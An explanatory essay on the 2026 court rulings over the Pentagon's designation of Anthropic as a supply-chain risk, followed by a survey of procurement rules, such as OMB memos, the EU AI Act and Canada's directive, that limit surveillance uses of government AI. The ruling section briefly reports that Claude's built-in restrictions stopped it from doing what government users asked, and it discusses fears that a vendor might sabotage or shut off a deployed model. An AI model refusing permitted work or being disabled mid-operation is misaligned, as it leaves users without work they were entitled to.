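On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She struck down that designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

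Much of her reasoning concerned the government's motive. The government's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo that an official, Emil Michael, wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Officials who really feared sabotage would have been unlikely to do either.

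The government's account of the danger changed as well. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. But Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model after delivering it, and the government stopped disputing this. It argued instead that Anthropic might supply a corrupted new version, though the department and its cloud providers test each version before use. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

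On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that a bad motive isn't necessary (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using old versions forever. The judges also noted more than one occasion when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On one of these occasions, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

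The two rulings are compatible on the law, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They conflict on motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the appeals court found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term it considered essential. Part of the difference may be that Lin was judging wider measures than the appeals court was. A contract dispute can explain why the department stopped using Claude in its own systems, but it can't easily explain why the wider measures made the housing finance regulator stop as well, or why they kept a firm that makes boots for the army from using Claude for its accounts.

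As a result, the department can still exclude Claude from its own supply chain, including the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are weak evidence for a forecast unless we also know how many similar requests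 the court turned down.

### Who should set the limits?

The best argument for the government is that it is accountable to voters, who can remove a president who misuses the army but can't remove the head of a software company. Writing for a think tank that backed the government in court, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The next company's limits might also be much less attractive than Anthropic's. For example, a supplier that disliked an elected government's policies could refuse to let its software support a lawful peacekeeping mission.

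Anthropic's limits on Claude could also cause practical problems during military operations. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them for permission if it needed an exception, which would be alarming for a commander under fire. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, but an official could reasonably wonder whether it would object the next time. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

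Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is older than the technology. Amodei told the department that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways that existing law "was not written to address". ICE's monitoring contract is an example. Court records, social media posts and property deeds may each be legal to collect, but until recently nobody had the staff to combine them for a million people. On weapons, the company argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, which a manufacturer is well placed to know. A supplier that refuses a job normally just loses the work, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

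I think the government is right that private companies shouldn't have the final say on how a democracy defends itself. That principle justifies buying from someone else, which Lin said the department was free to do, but not cutting a company off from customers who have nothing to do with the military. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

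Anthropic's limits would also have been weak protection for the public. The company couldn't check whether the department obeyed them, and they stop applying when the department changes supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. The surveillance limit protected "Americans", so it may not have covered the foreign residents whom immigration officers are looking for, who also lack the protection of a vote.

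### Did the Pentagon want to watch Americans?

The Pentagon would have wanted Anthropic's limit removed if it planned to use AI for mass surveillance at home, but also if it objected on principle to any supplier's limits. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Common Dreams quotes him calling the Pentagon's demand "a simple, commonsense request" and saying that no company would dictate operational decisions.

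If Parnell was right that such surveillance is already illegal, the department could have accepted that limit without losing much and disputed only the one on weapons. Its refusal is some evidence that it wanted more freedom to use AI at home, perhaps for things that are legal but that Anthropic would call mass surveillance. The evidence is weak, though, because Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, including those for products with no surveillance use, as we would expect if the department objected to vendors' limits in general. Lin's finding of retaliation doesn't settle the question either. If she is right, officials wanted to punish a critic to deter others, which is a serious abuse of power but a different one from buying AI to watch the population.

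The department's next contracts should be better evidence of its motives. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If the department accepted equivalent limits from OpenAI, hostility to Anthropic would explain the dispute better than a plan for surveillance. If it accepted no such limits, we would need to know which data it gives OpenAI. Satellite images and foreign intercepts would fit an ordinary military purpose, while bulk location records from American phones would be strong evidence that the department wanted the surveillance limit removed so that it could watch people in the United States.

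## Writing purchase rules that limit control uses

Anthropic's limits on Claude applied to the Pentagon only while it was buying from Anthropic. A legislature or budget office can, at every step of a purchase, set limits that apply whichever company wins the contract.

Suppose a city's transport department wants software that counts passengers on station cameras, so it can add trains when platforms fill up. This is an administrative use, but the police could later run face recognition on the same cameras. Good purchase rules would make it hard for them to do so quietly.

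| Step | Rule | Station example | How officials might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Stated purpose | Count passengers on each platform every five minutes | Write "improve station safety", which could cover almost anything |
| Need | Compared alternative | Check whether ticket-gate data would do | Compare the cameras only with doing nothing |
| Bidding | Open competition | A rival may offer sensors that can't record faces | Stay below the price that triggers a tender |
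| Before the award | Impact assessment | An outsider to the project asks what police could do with the footage | Call the project a pilot |
| Contract | Limits on reuse | No face matching, and deletion within an hour | Amend the contract later |
| Contract | Audit access | Inspectors can read a log of every search | Accept the vendor's claim that the log is a trade secret |
| Use | Appeals | A passenger whom police stop after an alert can dispute it | Never tell her about the alert |
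| Use | Publication | The city posts the contract and error rates | Withhold them as sensitive police material |
| Renewal | Expiry date | The system stops after three years unless the council votes to keep it | Make the vote a formality |

Several of the other rules depend on the stated purpose. If the purpose was "safety", an inspector who finds that someone searched the footage for a face can't call it misuse. The expiry date means that a system's supporters must explain why it should continue, instead of opponents having to find the time and votes to end it.

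### The American memos

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) describes the US budget office's AI memos as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that officials can follow. Two are now in force, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it.

For high-impact uses, OMB requires agencies to test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. The assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, and cover the data, the costs and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and, "when appropriate", let people appeal.

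The purchasing memo gives agencies some power over vendors. OMB tells agencies to run independent tests on data the vendor can't see, and vendors must give them the time and access to do so. The memo covers bids that agencies invited from the end of September 2025 onwards. It also covers older contracts once an agency uses an option to extend them.

The memos restrict reuse by vendors much more than reuse by agencies, which leaves the public less protected than the government. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Neither memo has a comparable ban on one agency using another's records for a new purpose, although privacy law still applies. M-25-21 encourages agencies to share data and generally requires them to share custom-built AI code and models with the rest of the government. An agency that significantly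 changes a system's purpose must reassess the system but may keep using it. OMB also recommends that agencies decide in advance when to retire a system, but it doesn't set an expiry date.

The safeguards have several exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The same officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", though the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are fully exempt. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so if an agency refused someone an appeal, that person would have to challenge the refusal under another law.

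The definition of AI leaves another gap because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Michigan's MiDAS and Robodebt's averaging both worked that way, so a federal agency could probably copy either one without triggering the safeguards for high-impact AI.

### Europe's bans and Canada's impact levels

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and since February 2025 it has banned outright the building of face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, and they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. They can search recorded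 footage under looser rules.

Many other uses in policing, border control and welfare count as high-risk. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, and public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Act was originally due to apply these duties from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and welfare. A public buyer can write the same duties into its contracts now instead of waiting for the Act to apply them.

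It is harder under the Act than under the American memos to argue that a system is too minor to regulate. A system on the high-risk list can escape the duties if it doesn't materially influence decisions, but never if it profiles people. Software that scores travellers would therefore still be subject to the duties even if an officer made every final decision. But the Act excludes military and national security uses, and it puts police and border systems in a part of the EU's register that the public can't read. Like the OMB memos, it also excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

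Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, does cover such software. It applies when a federal department uses a system to make or help make an administrative decision about someone. Officials answer a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and at the two highest levels a human must make the final decision. Departments must publish the assessment, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. A Canadian Robodebt would clearly fall under these rules. Cameras that monitor a crowd might not, because monitoring people doesn't necessarily lead to an administrative decision about any of them. Departments also assess their own systems, so they have some reason to choose the milder answers.

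### What agencies do with the rules

More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation in the 2025 American inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards, according to Brookings. That figure includes systems whose safeguards the agency described as "in process". Because it measures reporting, it may include systems that agencies tested without saying so and omit systems whose reported tests were useless. Agencies also published their inventories before the April 2026 deadline for putting the safeguards in place.

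FedScoop found that several agencies edited their lists around that deadline. Some added detail, but others removed the high-impact label, which also removes the duties attached to it. Officials often justified the 110 exemptions already in the inventory by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover more minor systems but would be harder for agencies to evade.

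GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions in depth at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, so one office could repeat another's mistake. The agreements date from 2018 to early 2025, before the current memos, so they aren't evidence of whether the memos have helped. A vague purpose can hurt the buyer as well as the public. The Defense Department first funded Maven, one of its AI programmes, without well-defined requirements, and officials then found they couldn't hold vendors to the weekly work they needed.

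American states have similar problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77 percent of the provisions as standard boilerplate, 5.3 percent as concerning transparency and 2.4 percent as concerning fairness and accountability. These percentages don't measure how strong the protections are, since one clear sentence can give an auditor full access. But some of the contracts last a decade or more, so a state can go years without a protection that its contract omits.

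### Purchases without a tender

Rules attached to a tender don't cover AI that a government acquires without one. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and concluded that most AI reaches city governments without a tender. Staff use free tools, pay with a government purchasing card, accept donations or join a contract that another government negotiated. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". The researchers based "most" on interviews rather than a count of purchases, and their sample leans towards large cities.

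Cities differed in who could stop a purchase. In one, every employee had to request a review before buying software, while in another, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting the IT office. When a vendor told one IT director that basic facts about its model's performance were "proprietary", she was able to refuse the purchase because her city required AI reviews. Reviewers elsewhere asked similar questions but could not refuse, and the purchases went ahead. Reviewers therefore need the authority to refuse a purchase, and reviews also need to cover free and donated software.

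Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) reports that British public bodies have signed more than 280 AI contracts without competition since Labour took office in 2024, for a total of over £500 million. Good Law Project, a campaign group that also brings lawsuits, used data from a company called Sell to State. It reports that the law did not require a tender for 60 percent of the contracts in the data.

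The group blames very high thresholds, citing one of £5.2 million for defence and security works. But "works" means construction in procurement law, so that threshold would rarely apply to software. The threshold it gives for councils is £207,720. If all the exempt contracts, about 168 of them, were below that figure, they would total at most £35 million, and the other contracts would account for more than nine-tenths of the money. Lowering the threshold would then open many more small purchases to competition, but very little more of the spending. To open much more of the spending, Parliament would have to tighten the exceptions that let officials award large contracts directly.

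A lack of competition isn't evidence of control. Under the largest contract in the data, two consultancies are paid to train civil servants. The data also miss some purchases, including a £240 million Defence Ministry contract with Palantir, because the search relied on AI-related words in the descriptions. Competition mainly helps by showing officials what else they could buy. It doesn't prevent them from buying an oppressive system, since companies can compete fairly to supply one.

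### Limits built into the technology

A transport department that wants to count people in its stations can require cameras that do the counting on the device, send out only the number and discard the picture. This limits police searches more reliably than a contract that forbids them, because there is no footage to search. To identify anyone, the police would have to replace the cameras' software, which is harder to do unnoticed than copying a file.

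Sometimes two offices really do need to compare records about named people. Suppose a welfare office wants to know which of its claimants also appear on a payroll list. With a method called private set intersection, each office scrambles its own list of identity numbers with a secret key. The offices exchange the scrambled lists, and each scrambles the other's list again. If the keys are a and b, a number h ends up as

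(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

The order of scrambling doesn't change the result, so a person on both lists has the same scrambled entry on each. The welfare office learns which claimants match without receiving the rest of the payroll list.

The mathematics protects people who don't match, but it doesn't determine whether the offices should be looking for matches. An immigration agency could use the same method to search health records for people it wants to deport. The method would not have protected anyone from Robodebt, where the harm came from what officials did with people who matched.

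Another method, differential privacy, adds random noise to statistics so that the results barely change whether or not any one person is in the data. A ministry could use it to publish how many farmers in each district acted on a forecast, but not to find a suspect, because that requires identifying a particular person. A reviewer can therefore use the method to test a ministry's purpose. If the ministry says it needs only totals but still insists on names, the reviewer should ask why it needs them.

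### How the public reacts

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people respond to the problems that these rules address. They showed 1,198 people in Britain descriptions of government work on taxes, welfare and bail. In some descriptions humans did the work, and in others AI did routine tasks with clear benefits. A third group described those benefits but also warned that the government could become unable to manage without AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

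Hearing only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also made people feel slightly less in control of government decisions. After any of the warnings, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. Between 66 and 71 percent of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

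People gave these reactions minutes after reading short descriptions, and the reactions may fade. Wuttke and colleagues also described problems without offering remedies, so we don't know whether a right of appeal or an independent audit would restore support. The results do suggest why publication has to be compulsory. A minister gains support by announcing what an AI system does well and loses it by explaining the risks, so a voluntary register will tend to contain good news.

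### Do strict rules stop the wrong projects?

Critics argue that these rules will delay useful services while security agencies obtain exemptions. When the White House (2025) released the two memos, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that by then the agency is no longer buying anything innovative. According to Brookings, a law meant to spare the public paperwork may also make agencies wait six to nine months for approval to survey users.

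Limits on sharing can do harm too. The federal disaster agency bought AI that assesses damage, but it didn't get the right to share the results with other federal and state agencies. A rule that stops the police from taking welfare records should still let a rescue team see which houses have collapsed.

Most of these delays, however, come from general purchasing, security and paperwork rules that are older than the AI safeguards. Brookings also blames a shortage of technical staff, cautious managers and budgets that agencies must plan long in advance. Reported AI use grew quickly while the safeguards were formally in force, but this is only weak evidence that they impose little burden, because so many agencies had not finished applying them.

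An impact assessment also takes a larger share of a small project's budget. Suppose a full assessment costs $100,000. That is 10 percent of the roughly $1 million that India's monsoon forecasts cost in 2025, but only 0.08 percent of ICE's $125 million contract for monitoring people. Requiring the same assessment for both would discourage the forecasts far more than the surveillance.

The complaint about exemptions is well founded. Veterans Affairs, which mostly provides care and benefits, has more uses labelled high-impact than any other American agency, so it must do much of the compliance work. Intelligence agencies are exempt, and Europe doesn't publish its register of police systems.

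It makes more sense to base review requirements on what officials can do to a person with the system's output. A forecast that farmers can ignore might need only a one-page form and an accuracy test. A system that picks out people to investigate, detain or cut off from benefits should need the full assessment, even if it is free, is only a pilot or uses simple rules. Where secrecy is justified, inspectors with security clearance could carry out the assessment, and the secrecy exemption could expire with the contract.

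A government that wants more control has little reason to pass purchase rules that limit control uses of AI. It may still pass them if it expects to lose the next election, because the rules will then bind its opponents.
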